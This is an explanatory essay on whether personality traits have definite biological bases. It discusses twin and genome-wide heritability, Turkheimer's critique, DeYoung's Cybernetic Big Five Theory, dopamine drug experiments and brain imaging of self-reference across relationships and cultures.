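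The twin formula may also overestimate heritability. Identical twins are often more than twice as similar in personality as fraternal twins, which can't happen if genetic effects only add up. Suppose the correlations are 0.45 and 0.20. The formula gives a heritability of 0.50, which is impossible because identical twins share all their genes and correlate at only 0.45. One explanation is that some versions of a gene are recessive and matter only in people who have two copies. Fraternal twins share such effects only a quarter of the time. If we allow for this and ignore the shared home, additive effects account for 0.35 of the variance and recessive effects for 0.10. A standard genome-wide search would miss most of that 0.10. Alternatively, the twins may exaggerate their differences when they fill in the questionnaire, in which case there is less heritability to find.

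Fieder and Huber looked for recessive effects in about 7,800 people from Wisconsin. They measured how much of each person's DNA lay in long stretches where both copies were the same, which gives recessive variants more chances to act. People with more of these stretches tended to be less open, but the association explained less than 0.2% of the variance in openness. Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five* reports that Michel Nivard, a senior member of the consortium, expects some genetic influence to remain unexplained even after geneticists map the rare variants.

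### Which tissues and cells the genes point to

Genes active in the brain account for a disproportionate share of the heritability of personality, while genes active in the thyroid, blood or skin account for essentially none. This fits the expectation that personality depends on the brain, but it does little to narrow the search.

Gupta and colleagues looked for the tissues in which trait-related variants alter gene activity. For neuroticism they found 175 genes, with the most associations in regions as far apart as the frontal cortex, the cerebellum at the back of the head and the caudate deep inside the brain. The 2025 study found that genes active in the prefrontal cortex were over-represented for every trait except agreeableness. But the prefrontal cortex is large and has many functions, and most genes active there are also active elsewhere in the brain.

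The results for cell types are similar. For all five traits, the associations concentrate in genes that neurons use and that tolerate damage poorly. The neurons that release dopamine or serotonin were not among the cell types that stood out most, although some theories connect these chemicals with particular traits. The traits also involve very similar groups of genes. The rankings of these groups correlate at 0.72 on average between traits, although the genetic correlations between the traits average only 0.19. So the evidence doesn't link extraversion to one kind of cell and neuroticism to another. It provides a little information about location and almost no support for separability, two of the criteria for a definite character.

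### Do many genes mean a diffuse realizer?

A trait with thousands of genetic causes could still depend on one small part of the brain, because genes act through development and many of them can affect the same mechanism. If boldness depended entirely on how strongly one small cluster of neurons responds to threats, thousands of genes could affect that response by influencing how the cells grow, which connections they make, or how quickly they break down a chemical messenger. A genome-wide search would then find thousands of tiny effects, just as it does now.

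A single genetic cause doesn't imply narrow effects either. Huntington's disease comes from a mutation in one gene, yet it causes both dementia and involuntary movements. The number of genetic causes is therefore a poor guide to how broad their effects are.

Some genetic variants may affect personality through a person's environment. In UK Biobank, people with a higher polygenic index for openness tended to move to cosmopolitan neighbourhoods, and living there may have made them more open still. A variant that works this way could have a real, replicable effect on personality but be useless for finding a neural circuit.

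The results bear more directly on whether the same brain mechanism underlies a trait in everyone. About 16,000 variants are involved, so two people with very different sets of them can have the same extraversion score. *Uncovering the complex genetics of human character* notes that different genetic networks can lead to the same outcome. These networks might act through the same brain mechanism or through different ones that produce similar behaviour, and the genetic data can't show which.

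### Turkheimer's argument

The behaviour geneticist Turkheimer (2016) argues that heritability is much weaker evidence about mechanisms than people assume. Divorce is heritable, in that people who are genetically more alike are more alike in whether they divorce, but nobody expects to find a divorce mechanism in the brain. Genes affect marriages through temper, drinking, looks, income and much else. Turkheimer calls this kind of correlation between genetic similarity and divorce a weak genetic explanation. A strong one would trace the differences to a specific genetic mechanism, as the Huntington's mutation explains why dementia and involuntary movements occur together. Practically every human difference is heritable, so the heritability of extraversion gives no reason to expect a strong explanation.

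He supports this with a finding from twin research. If neuroticism had its own genetic mechanism, we might expect genetic influences to group traits differently from the way trait scores do. Instead, researchers find the same five factors whether they analyse genetic differences, environmental differences or the trait scores themselves. On this view, genetic analysis only recovers the personality structure already seen in the scores.

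Turkheimer also predicted that genome-wide searches would find tiny associations that depend heavily on context and never add up to a theory of development. He was right about the size but seems to have been wrong about the dependence on context, at least within the Western populations that the consortium compared. Schwaba and colleagues found that genetic effects correlated at 0.86 on average between groups of countries and at 0.80 between age groups. They also recovered 84% of the variants from the previous large study, although the two studies shared some participants. Agreeableness fits Turkheimer's prediction better, with a correlation of only 0.65 between groups of countries.

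More direct evidence comes from single questionnaire items. If worry reflects general neuroticism twice as strongly as guilt does, a genetic variant that acts through general neuroticism should affect worry twice as much as guilt, while a variant with a narrower effect need not. Schwaba and colleagues report that many variants affected 12 neuroticism items in the expected proportions, while others affected worry and tension but not loneliness or guilt. The proportional effects suggest that neuroticism is more than a label for unrelated habits.

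But a common pathway need not be a brain mechanism devoted to neuroticism. A variant that caused chronic pain, for example, might also make people feel more worried, lonely and guilty. The consortium's thousand or so variants do not yet provide the kind of strong explanation that Turkheimer asked for.

Turkheimer's comparison with divorce is limited because a divorce requires a spouse and a court, so no state of one person's brain could realize it. Extraversion is a tendency of a single person, and something in that person plausibly realizes it, even if the details differ between extraverts. Turkheimer places human differences on a scale of complexity from Huntington's disease to divorce, and he leaves open where extraversion belongs.

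## Theory: traits as settings of goal-seeking systems

Turkheimer left open whether extraversion has its own mechanism, but other psychologists have proposed one. In the 1960s Hans Eysenck suggested that introverts have more easily aroused brains and so need less stimulation. Jeffrey Gray later attributed traits to separate brain systems for pursuing rewards and responding to threats. Cloninger's model, which *Dopaminergic Gene Polymorphisms and Personality Traits in Athletes* summarizes, links each of three temperaments to a chemical messenger: novelty seeking to dopamine, harm avoidance to serotonin and reward dependence to noradrenaline.

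*Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (DeYoung, 2014) offers a more comprehensive account, explaining the five traits as differences in how people pursue goals. It responds to a common criticism, noted in *Critical Analysis of The Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (Andres, 2021), that the Big Five come from adjectives and questionnaires, with no theory of why these traits exist.

### A person as a goal-seeking system

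Cybernetics is the study of systems that pursue goals and use feedback to correct their errors. A simple example is a thermostat that sets a heater's output by the rule

heat = k × (target temperature − room temperature)

If the target is 20°C and the room is at 18°C, a thermostat with k = 1 kilowatt per degree produces 2 kilowatts of heat, and one with k = 0.5 produces 1 kilowatt. The two have the same design and goal but differ in the parameter k, which sets how strongly they respond to an error, whatever the target is.

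DeYoung describes human action as a cycle with five stages:

1. A goal becomes active.
2. The person selects an action.
3. The person carries it out.
4. The person interprets the outcome.
5. The person compares the outcome with the goal, and then takes up a new goal, tries again or gives up.

Most of these stages overlap in practice. People constantly interpret events and check them against their expectations, but they can rarely perform more than one action at once, so DeYoung builds the cycle around action.

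In this theory, every intact human brain has the mechanisms that run the cycle, and traits result from differences in the parameters of those mechanisms. Both genes and experience influence the parameters. DeYoung distinguishes traits from characteristic adaptations, which are the goals, interpretations of the world and strategies a person has learned. A tendency counts as a trait if it is a response to something found in every human culture, such as rewards, threats or other people. Being argumentative is a trait because people argue in every culture, but being a trial lawyer is a characteristic adaptation because not every culture has trial lawyers.

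If DeYoung is right, a person's character depends on both the brain's settings and the contents of memory. Devotion to a particular cause would be stored in memory, as would most of what people believe about themselves, so even a complete list of the brain's settings would leave both out. He points out that trait questionnaires therefore measure settings indirectly, through people's learned interpretations of their own behaviour.

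Settings also don't determine what someone does at every moment. When researchers ask people repeatedly during the day how they are acting and feeling, each person's answers vary widely, and introverts have some quite extraverted moments. But each person's average is very stable from one week to the next. DeYoung equates the trait with this tendency to return to a typical level.

### The proposed function of each trait

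| Trait | Proposed function | Stages most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Responding to rewards and pursuing them | Activating goals |
| Neuroticism | Defending against threat, punishment and uncertainty | Comparing outcomes with goals |
| Openness | Exploring and making sense of information | Interpreting outcomes |
| Conscientiousness | Protecting long-term goals and rules from distraction | Activating goals, selecting actions and carrying them out |
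| Agreeableness | Coordinating one's own goals with other people's | All of them |

These are only the closest matches. DeYoung rejects a scheme with one trait per stage, because most of the mechanisms affect several stages.

DeYoung explains extraversion as a stronger response to rewards, meaning anything that signals progress towards a goal. Extraverts seek company because many human rewards are social. On this account, introverts are less energized by possible rewards but are not necessarily absorbed in their own thoughts. DeYoung also divides extraversion into assertiveness, which mainly reflects wanting a reward, and enthusiasm, which mainly reflects enjoying it.

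Neuroticism depends on how readily a person reacts defensively when what happens doesn't match what they expect or want. When a friend doesn't reply to a message, one person may send a second message, while another may start to worry about the friendship.

Agreeableness fits the scheme less well. A system could pursue goals without caring about anyone else's, and DeYoung explains the trait by the fact that humans live in groups. So he does not derive all five traits from goal pursuit alone.

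The evidence for these functions is uneven. DeYoung considers the link between extraversion and reward fairly well supported, partly because extraverts learn better when experimenters reward them, but he calls conscientiousness perhaps the least understood of the five traits. He cites studies that linked extraversion and conscientiousness to the volumes of particular prefrontal regions, but Chen and Canli's later meta-analysis did not confirm such links.

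### Stability, plasticity and neuromodulators

People who are conscientious also tend to be agreeable and low in neuroticism. DeYoung calls the shared part of these traits Stability, the capacity to keep pursuing a goal despite impulses and upsets. Extraversion and openness also tend to go together, and he calls their shared part Plasticity, the tendency to explore and to form new goals, interpretations and strategies. A person can be high in both, because the opposite of Stability is instability and the opposite of Plasticity is rigidity.

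In one study of 400 everyday behaviours, people high in Stability did less of nearly everything related to that trait, such as losing their temper or going without sleep. People high in Plasticity did more of nearly everything related to theirs, such as telling jokes and attending public lectures.

Some psychologists suspect that these two broad traits are by-products of how people fill in questionnaires. Someone who wants to look good may claim to be hard-working, kind and calm, which would make the three traits correlate even if they had nothing else in common. In *Stability and Plasticity*, Pham describes a newer study by DeYoung and three colleagues that tested such explanations using ratings by participants and their peers, and data from several cultures. The study found strong evidence that the two traits are more than statistical artefacts. But traits can also go together for social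 reasons, for example if parents encourage both self-control and kindness.

DeYoung hypothesizes that serotonin is the main biological basis of Stability and dopamine the main basis of Plasticity. Both are neuromodulators. Most signals in the brain pass quickly from one nerve cell to particular others, but neuromodulators come from small groups of cells deep in the brain whose fibres reach many regions, where they change how strongly other cells respond to signals. Dopamine's main reward pathway, for instance, runs from the midbrain to the striatum, deep in the brain, and to parts of the frontal lobe. Dopamine's effect differs between cells because it excites them through some types of receptor and inhibits them through others.

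A change in the supply of a neuromodulator can therefore affect many processes at once. This is loosely similar to steering a language model, where adding one direction affects all later layers. It makes neuromodulators a plausible basis for very broad traits. In an earlier paper, *The neuromodulator of exploration*, DeYoung predicted that people high in Plasticity would have higher overall levels of dopamine. He acknowledged that the only evidence so far was indirect and came from separate findings that dopamine plays a part in extraversion and in openness.

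### Drug tests of dopamine and extraversion

If extraverts and introverts differ in their dopamine systems, a drug that acts on dopamine should affect them differently. Many experiments have used sulpiride, which blocks D2 dopamine receptors. Some of these receptors sit on the cells that release dopamine and limit how much they release. Low doses are thought to block mainly these receptors, which would increase dopamine, while higher doses also block receptors on the receiving cells and so reduce dopamine's effect.

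In several early studies, sulpiride affected introverts and extraverts in opposite ways. It improved introverts' performance on a memory task and a virtual ball-catching task but impaired extraverts' performance. In another experiment, 200 mg had opposite effects on a slow rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. *Paradoxical dopaminergic drug effects in extraversion* (Chavanon, Wacker and Stemmler, 2013) followed up these findings in 80 men who scored extremely high or low in agentic extraversion, the assertive and ambitious side of the trait. Each man took a placebo or 50, 200 or 400 mg of sulpiride, and the researchers recorded his brain activity over five hours. They suggest that the drug acts more strongly on the brake receptors in highly extraverted men. But if the groups were of equal size, only about ten men at each extreme took each dose.

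*The Selective Dopamine D2 Blocker Sulpiride Modulates the Relationship Between Agentic Extraversion* used a better measure of the trait, averaging participants' self-ratings with ratings by their romantic partners. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.60 for extraversion. Sulpiride changed how the trait was related to executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and control their actions.

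A larger experiment did not find the expected difference. Ohmann, Kuper and Wacker (2020), in *A low dosage of the dopamine D2-receptor antagonist sulpiride affects effort allocation*, gave 102 men 200 mg of sulpiride and 101 men a placebo. In each round, a man saw his odds of being paid and a rate of 1 to 5 cents per key press, then had 20 seconds to press as often as he liked. The researchers had registered their main predictions before looking at the data. They expected the drug to increase effort overall, to increase it in introverts and to reduce it in extraverts.

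The drug group instead made about four fewer clicks per round, against an average of 121, and extraversion made no significant difference to the effect. Extraversion correlated with clicking at 0.09 in the placebo group and 0.21 in the drug group. With groups of this size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the correlations of about

2.8 × √(1/99 + 1/98) = 0.40

which would be a change from 0.20 to −0.20, for example. The observed difference was 0.12 in the wrong direction, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.40. The result is therefore good evidence against a large reversal on this task, but a small one remains possible. Men on the drug also pressed the key more slowly in practice rounds without pay, so it may have affected their movements more than their motivation.

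*Individual differences in dopamine-related traits influence mood effects of dopamine D2-antagonist* (Chuang, Augustat and colleagues, 2025) tested mood in 293 men and women, half of whom took 400 mg of sulpiride and half a placebo. The researchers told half of each group that they had taken a mood-lifting drug and the rest that the capsules were inactive. Sulpiride tended to raise positive mood in introverts and lower it in extraverts, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The result was clearer for anhedonia, a lack of pleasure and positive feeling (p = 0.008). The two traits correlated at −0.54, so these results overlap, and the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance.

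Two other findings complicate the link between extraversion and dopamine. Sulpiride greatly increased prolactin, a hormone that dopamine normally suppresses, but the increase was unrelated to extraversion. Telling people that they had taken an antidepressant also raised introverts' mood, whichever capsule they had actually taken. A treatment can therefore affect introverts and extraverts differently without containing a dopamine drug, although expectations might act partly through dopamine.

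### Why the results are hard to interpret

Researchers often explain the opposite effects by an inverted U, in which people perform best with a medium level of dopamine activity. Suppose that performance is

20 − (d − 5)²

where d is dopamine activity, that extraverts always have 2 units more than introverts, and that a drug adds 2 units to everyone. What happens depends on where people start:

| Starting levels (introvert, extravert) | Introvert's performance | Extravert's performance |
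|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | rises from 4 to 16 | rises from 16 to 20 |
| 3 and 5 | rises from 16 to 20 | falls from 20 to 16 |
| 5 and 7 | falls from 20 to 16 | falls from 16 to 4 |

The same theory can accommodate a benefit to both groups, harm to both, or opposite effects. Researchers can also appeal to uncertainty about whether a given dose raises or lowers dopamine activity, as Ohmann and colleagues did when their result was the opposite of what they predicted. A failed prediction is therefore weak evidence against the theory.

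Measuring dopamine separately would make the predictions stricter. Positron emission tomography, which tracks a radioactive tracer in the brain, can estimate how many dopamine receptors a person has or how much dopamine the brain makes. Chuang and colleagues cite evidence that 400 mg of sulpiride increases motivation specifically in people who make relatively little dopamine. To support DeYoung's theory, the scans would also have to show that dopamine function varies with extraversion or Plasticity. Receptor counts alone would not be enough, because someone with fewer receptors might release more dopamine.

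DeYoung's hypothesis that serotonin underlies Stability is even harder to assess, and the failed candidate-gene studies of serotonin give it little support. A direct test would involve changing people's serotonin function for weeks and having others rate their behaviour. If the hypothesis is right, conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional calm should all shift together, so a drug that only reduced anxiety would not be enough to support it.

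### Many functions, many causes

Another objection is that dopamine does too many things to explain a trait. *Dopaminergic foundations of personality and individual differences*, an editorial introducing sixteen articles on the subject, concluded that dopamine plays a role in personality but does not match any single trait one-to-one. DeYoung answers that dopamine has a broad function, exploration, which involves two kinds of dopamine cell. One kind signals how valuable something is, which he links to extraversion, and the other signals that something deserves attention, which he links to openness. *The relationship between personality traits and Alzheimer’s disease* similarly treats serotonin and dopamine as parts of larger regulatory systems, not as isolated causes of traits.

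Traits also depend on many mechanisms, as DeYoung accepts. In his model, several parameters of the reward system together determine how sensitive a person is to reward, and this sensitivity produces talkativeness, drive and good spirits. This account is reasonable, but it makes the theory less specific, because one extravert might release more dopamine while another responds more strongly to the same amount.

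Statistical patterns across people also need not hold within each person. People who exercise a lot tend to have slower resting hearts, but anyone's heart speeds up during exercise. Similarly, finding five dimensions of difference between people does not show that each person contains five mechanisms. DeYoung agrees, but argues that variation in some set of mechanisms must still produce the five dimensions. He proposes a theory of which mechanisms these are, but warns that they are much less well established than the traits.

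*Embodied Cognition and the Structure of Personality* describes how DeYoung and Safron later combined the theory with active inference, the idea that organisms act and revise their expectations to keep prediction errors small. Stability and Plasticity remain central. The combined theory gives a more general account of goal pursuit, but it does not by itself identify the brain parameters that differ between people.

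### A setting without a single location

If DeYoung is right, a trait could be realized by a setting that influences processing in much of the brain. Water pressure in a house is similar, since it has an exact value and affects every tap but isn't located in any single one. Such a trait could be definite even though a search for the responsible region would fail. Some parts of the explanation might still have a location, because the cells that supply dopamine occupy a small area and the reward system is only part of the brain.

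Such a setting would be hard to separate from other functions. Dopamine affects movement as well as motivation, which is one reason Ohmann and colleagues could not be sure what their drug had changed. People with the same trait score might also have different settings.

A single dose of a drug can show at most that dopamine affects how people act or feel for a few hours. Experimenters can also get introverts to behave like extraverts for a while, but this does not make them extraverts. To show that a setting controls the trait, researchers would have to change the setting for long enough to see whether the person's average behaviour moves to a new level and stays there.

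## Brain imaging of self-judgement, across relationships and cultures

In DeYoung's theory, most of what people believe about themselves is stored in memory, separately from the settings that make up their traits. These beliefs are easier to study than the settings because researchers can scan people's brains while asking them to judge their own character, a method that grew out of a memory experiment.

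### The self-reference effect

Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker (1977), in *Self-Reference and the Encoding of Personal Information*, showed 40 adjectives to 32 students, one at a time. Before each adjective, the student saw one of four questions:

- Is it in big letters?
- Does it rhyme with a given word?
- Does it mean the same as a given word?
- Does it describe you?

Each student answered each question for ten of the adjectives. Then, without warning, they were given three minutes to write down as many of the adjectives as they could remember. They recalled the most from the question about themselves, fewer from the question about meaning, and the fewest from the questions about letters and rhymes. Psychologists call this advantage of self-judgement the self-reference effect. Among the adjectives from the question about themselves, the students remembered those they had accepted better than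 those they had rejected.

Rogers and colleagues concluded that people carry an organized summary of what they are like, and that comparing a new word with this summary helps them remember it. An earlier experiment by two of them and another colleague supports this idea. People rated themselves on 84 adjectives, and two and a half months later they studied half of these and tried to pick them out of the full set. The better an unstudied adjective described them, the more often they wrongly remembered studying it.

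Symons and Johnson (1997), in *The Self-Reference Effect in Memory*, pooled two decades of studies and confirmed the effect, but they explain it by ordinary memory processes rather than by a special place for the self in memory. A word is easier to recall if you connect it with other things you know or with other words on the list. Judging whether a word describes you encourages both. "Stubborn" may remind you of a particular argument, and you may group it with "impatient" as something your family complains about. Looking for a synonym encourages less of this. When the comparison task encouraged both kinds of connection, the advantage of self-judgement shrank.

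The effect also shrank when the comparison task was judging another person rather than a word's meaning, and its size depended on who that person was. Researchers had described both the television host Johnny Carson and participants' own mothers as "familiar", but people know their mothers far more intimately. Symons and Johnson found that intimacy predicted the size of the effect and familiarity did not. *Emotion and the self* describes a 1979 experiment in which Bower and Gilligan found that relating words to one's mother helped memory as much as relating them to oneself.

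Newer experiments suggest that the self keeps some memory advantage even over people we are close to. They use an incidental version of the task, in which words appear with a person but participants don't have to judge whether the words fit. Kim and Philipps (2026), in *The self-specificity of the incidental self-reference effect*, found that people remembered words paired with themselves best, followed by those paired with someone close to them and then those paired with a stranger. Participants rated the close person as just as familiar as themselves but less relevant to who they are, so familiarity alone can't explain the order. These results suggest that the self differs from a close friend or a mother by degree.

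### The scanning task

Brain researchers adopted the questions almost unchanged. In a well-known 2002 experiment, *Finding the self?*, Kelley and colleagues had volunteers judge whether an adjective described them, described another person or appeared in capitals. If researchers subtract the activity for capitals from the activity for self-judgement, the remainder includes everything that self-judgement involves and checking letters does not, such as understanding the word, thinking about a person and remembering past events. Subtracting the activity for judging someone else instead removes much of this, so what is left is more likely to concern the self.

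*Activation of Anterior Insula during Self-Reflection* (Modinos, Ormel and Aleman, 2009) compared judgements about oneself with judgements about another person and about general knowledge. Sixteen students in the Netherlands each chose an acquaintance, such as a classmate, whom they knew well enough to judge but had no strong feelings about. In the scanner they answered yes or no to 90 short sentences. A third were about themselves ("I am a good friend"), a third about the acquaintance ("OTHER can be trusted") and a third about general knowledge ("You need water to live"). Each sentence lasted four seconds, and the sentences were grouped in blocks of six of the same kind.

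Judging oneself or an acquaintance activated a common set of regions at the front and back of the brain more than answering general-knowledge questions did. The medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was more active for the self than for the acquaintance. So were the neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex and the left anterior insula, a region that helps people sense the state of their own body. Response times were about the same in all three conditions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the extra activity for the self.

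This kind of experiment needs fewer people than the brain-wide association studies described earlier, for which 16 would be far too few. It compares conditions within each person, so differences between people largely cancel. By the same reasoning as before, a single test on n people has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 2.8/√n standard deviations, which is 0.70 for 16 people and 0.47 for 35. Such studies can find large differences between judging oneself and judging others, but they will often miss small ones.

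### The cortical midline structures

Georg Northoff and his colleagues proposed that self-judgement depends on the cortical midline structures, a group of regions along the inner surfaces of the two hemispheres. By Modinos and colleagues' account, a meta-analysis by his team concluded that these regions, together with deeper ones, form a module for processing information about the self. Several later meta-analyses also found midline activity when people judged themselves, compared with a task about words. Potvin, Gamache and Lungu (2019), in *A Functional Neuroimaging Meta-Analysis of Self-Related Processing in Schizophrenia*, summarize the roles that reviewers have proposed for the main regions:

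| Region | Proposed role in self-judgement |
|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate cortex | Directing attention to oneself |
| Posterior cingulate cortex | Retrieving memories of one's own life |
| Lower medial prefrontal cortex | Marking information about oneself as emotionally important |
| Upper medial prefrontal cortex | Deciding whether a trait applies to oneself or to someone else |

The last role in the table already covers other people, and judging a friend presumably also takes attention, memory and emotion. So the table could be entirely right even if none of its regions is used only for the self.

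Electrical recordings from the scalp show self-related activity in roughly the same places. *EEG Correlates of Self-Referential Processing*, a review by Knyazev (2013), found this activity most often in regions that overlap with the default mode network, particularly the medial prefrontal cortex. This is useful support because the recordings don't depend on blood oxygen, which Epp and colleagues found to be an unreliable guide to activity in that network. But scalp recordings locate activity much less precisely than scanners do.

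### Oneself, friends and strangers

The midline does not seem to be specific to the self, because its response to judging someone else depends on who that person is. Abraham (2013) reports in *The World According to Me* that the medial prefrontal cortex generally responds more strongly, and lower down, when the other person is more similar to oneself. A 2012 meta-analysis by Denny and colleagues also found a gradient within this region between judgements of oneself and of others.

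The difference in brain activity between judging oneself and judging someone else can disappear when the other person is a close friend. In *The Self-Concept Is Represented in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Levorsen, Aoki and colleagues (2023) had 35 Japanese students judge themselves and a close friend, and no brain region was significantly more active for one than for the other. They note that earlier studies disagree, and that several, including one that recorded from electrodes in the brain, also found no difference. In a second experiment, reported in *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* (Levorsen, Aoki and colleagues, 2025), they tested another 35 students and again found no region more active for the self.

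A region in the posterior cingulate cortex was more active for the friend than for the self. Modinos and colleagues had found a similar result for an acquaintance in the neighbouring precuneus. Although the two teams name the regions differently, the peaks are only about 4 millimetres apart. So one part of the midline seems to respond more to other people than to oneself, which counts against a theory that treats the whole midline as a module for the self.

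Everyday social judgements often involve oneself and someone else at once. Finlayson-Short, Davey and Harrison (2020), in *Neural correlates of integrated self and social processing*, showed 98 young people photographs of strangers' faces and asked how much they related to each person. As a control, participants judged how far apart the eyes were. Rating relatedness activated the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, and activity there also varied with how much participants related to the face. However, participants related most to happy faces and least to angry ones, and the analysis of relatedness grouped trials by rating alone, so some of this variation may reflect the expression on the face.

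### Is the self special?

Gillihan and Farah's 2005 review *Is self special?* and a 2009 review by Legrand and Ruby questioned whether experiments like these had found anything specific to the self. According to Levorsen and colleagues, the critics argued that midline activity reflects general processes used to judge both oneself and others. For example, to decide whether "patient" describes you or your brother, you recall past occasions and draw a conclusion from them. Modinos and colleagues discuss a related criticism, that many early studies did not ask participants to judge another person, so their results might show only how the brain handles information about people in general.

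Adding such a condition addresses the second criticism but not the first. If the medial prefrontal cortex simply retrieved memories and had no special connection with the self, it would still respond more to the self than to a classmate, because most people have more memories of themselves. This explanation fits the difference that Modinos and colleagues found between the self and an acquaintance. It also fits the absence of a difference between the self and a close friend, although the studies differed in their tasks, analyses and countries too.

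Abraham proposes instead that the lower medial prefrontal cortex responds to whatever matters to us personally. A favourite coffee mug can matter to someone without being part of who they are. In one of her experiments, participants read sentences in which an ordinary person met or heard about someone, and decided whether this could happen in the real world. That someone was a person close to the participant, such as their mother, a famous person such as George Bush, or a fictional character such as Cinderella. Although participants didn't have to judge themselves or anyone else's character, the region responded most to their friends and family, less to celebrities and least to fictional characters.

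Abraham also describes an experiment by Sui and colleagues in which participants learned to associate plain shapes with themselves, their best friend or a stranger. Participants responded faster to the shape that stood for themselves, and their lower medial prefrontal cortex was more active when they saw it. This result fits personal relevance well but is hard to explain by memory alone, because participants had no lifetime of memories linking the shape to themselves.

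The relevance account is difficult to distinguish from its rivals. Your mother matters more to you than Cinderella does, but you have also met her, know more about her and have stronger feelings about her. Abraham herself treats familiarity and relevance as going together. To separate these factors, researchers need items that differ in only one of them, and they need to measure more than the overall strength of a region's response.

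### What the patterns of activity add

Two judgements can activate a region equally and still produce different patterns within it. Suppose that a region has only four voxels:

| Judgement | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About oneself | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| About a friend | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An ordinary map shows no difference because the averages are equal. The patterns are partly similar, with a correlation of 0.5, but checking whether voxel 2 or voxel 3 is more active tells them apart. The answer to "do the self and a friend overlap in the brain?" can therefore depend on whether the question is about the average, the similarity or the chance of telling the two apart.

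Levorsen and colleagues used patterns of brain activity to study what information about the self the medial prefrontal cortex holds. Earlier studies had mostly assumed that it tracks how well a word describes someone. But many things describe a person without being part of their self-image, such as right-handedness, which most right-handed people rarely think about.

The 2023 paper contains two experiments, the first with 28 students and the second with the 35 who also judged a friend. The procedure was much the same in both:

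1. Students completed the sentence "I ___" at least 30 times, with answers such as "play guitar" or "hate prawns".
2. The researchers added items of their own to make a list of 80. "Right-handed" describes most people but matters little to them, while "school trip" evokes memories without describing anyone.
3. The students rated every item for how well it described them, how important it was to their identity, how positive it was, how familiar it was and how vividly it brought back the past.
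4. For each student, the researchers chose 40 items on which these ratings were as unrelated as possible.
5. In the scanner, the students judged six times over whether each item described them. They also did a control task with the same items. In the first experiment they judged whether each item was a noun, and in the second whether it described their friend.
6. The researchers compared all 780 pairs of items, to see whether pairs with similar ratings also produced similar patterns of activity.

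For the ratings, they defined the similarity of two items as

similarity = 7 − |rating of the first − rating of the second|

so two items with importance ratings of 6 and 5 have a similarity of 6, and items rated 6 and 1 have a similarity of 2. For the brain, they correlated the two patterns within a small sphere of up to 123 voxels and repeated this for spheres throughout the brain. A regression then estimated how far each kind of rating predicted the similarity of the patterns, with the others held constant.

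In both experiments, items of similar importance to the student's identity produced similar patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex. How well the items described the student had no significant effect there, nor did familiarity, memories, pleasantness or importance to the friend's identity. The strength of the activity, as opposed to its pattern, was unrelated to any of these ratings of the student or the friend. This is fairly good evidence against familiarity and memory as complete explanations. The researchers had registered the main prediction of the second experiment in advance.

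Levorsen and colleagues call the region a locus of the self-concept, organized by importance and not by description. This claim is stronger than the results support. Samples of 28 and 35 people could easily be too small to detect a weak effect of description, and finding a significant effect of importance but not of description doesn't show that the two effects differ.

They also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns into categories, to tell items that mattered to the student's identity from items that mattered equally to the friend's. It was right 63% of the time for items of middling importance and 56% for unimportant items. For the most important items, where a code for the self should presumably be clearest, it was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The data for these items were noisier, which may explain the failure. The successes are also ambiguous.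 The students judged themselves in one condition and their friend in the other, so any difference between the two tasks could have helped the classifier, whether or not it involved importance.

The location was not very consistent. The area found in the first experiment had 306 voxels and the area found in the second had 280, but they shared only 25. Levorsen and colleagues suspect that different people use different parts of the medial prefrontal cortex for the same job. Their method allows for this to some extent, since it compares patterns within each person and then tests only whether the results fall in nearby places. Two students could have completely different patterns for "important to me" and both results would support the conclusion. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that self-knowledge takes the same form in everyone.

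The 2025 study examined how much of the pattern for self-judgement also occurs in other inward-looking tasks. The students judged themselves and a friend on traits such as honesty and greed. They also reported how pictures made them feel, and they filled in missing words in descriptions of their own memories. Each task had a control, such as judging whether a picture showed an indoor or an outdoor scene.

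All of these tasks activated the medial prefrontal cortex in patterns similar to the one for self-judgement, but a classifier could still distinguish judgements of the self from judgements of the friend 63% of the time. The students took slightly longer to judge themselves, but the classifier could not reliably sort slow trials from fast ones, so speed probably doesn't explain the difference.

Together, the patterns for the friend, feelings and memories accounted for 79% of the variation in the self-judgement pattern that could be explained given the noise in the scans. The critics of the special self were therefore largely right about what the region does. The remaining fifth may be specific to the self, as Levorsen and colleagues suggest, but it could also come from a general process that the other three tasks didn't involve. The 79% is a rough estimate. The self and friend conditions shared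 a control task, which makes their patterns look more alike, while the other tasks used different pictures and texts, which makes their patterns look less like the self-judgement pattern.

Other teams have also found distinct brain patterns for the self and for other people. Levorsen and colleagues cite Courtney and Meyer, who compared people at different social distances, and Parelman and colleagues, who separated overlapping patterns of thought about oneself and others. The patterns may differ because people draw on different information, such as shared experiences when judging a friend and general knowledge when judging a celebrity. If so, a pattern that changes with closeness may reflect the source of the information, and doesn't necessarily mean that the brain has made close friends part of the self.

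### Does the neural self differ between cultures?

Psychologists often contrast independent cultures, where people see themselves as separate individuals, with interdependent ones, where close relationships are a larger part of who they are. If this is right, thinking about one's mother and thinking about oneself might produce more similar brain activity in Chinese people than in Westerners. Zhu and colleagues tested this in 2007. According to Abraham, the medial prefrontal cortex was more active in Chinese than in Western participants, both when they thought about themselves and when they thought about their mothers. The proposed explanation was that in an interdependent culture, people's ideas of themselves and of those close to them are more tightly connected.

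Memory research provides some support. According to *The self-reference effect as a behavioral indicator of identity disturbances*, studies have linked belonging to a non-Western culture with a weaker self-reference effect. One would expect this if relating information to other people helped memory nearly as much as relating it to oneself.

But equal activity for oneself and one's mother would not show that the brain represents them in the same way. In both of Levorsen and colleagues' comparisons, Japanese students' medial prefrontal cortex was about as active for a friend as for the self, yet a classifier could tell the patterns apart. The similar activity therefore does not by itself show an interdependent self, and without a Western group doing the same task, we can't tell whether culture contributed to it.

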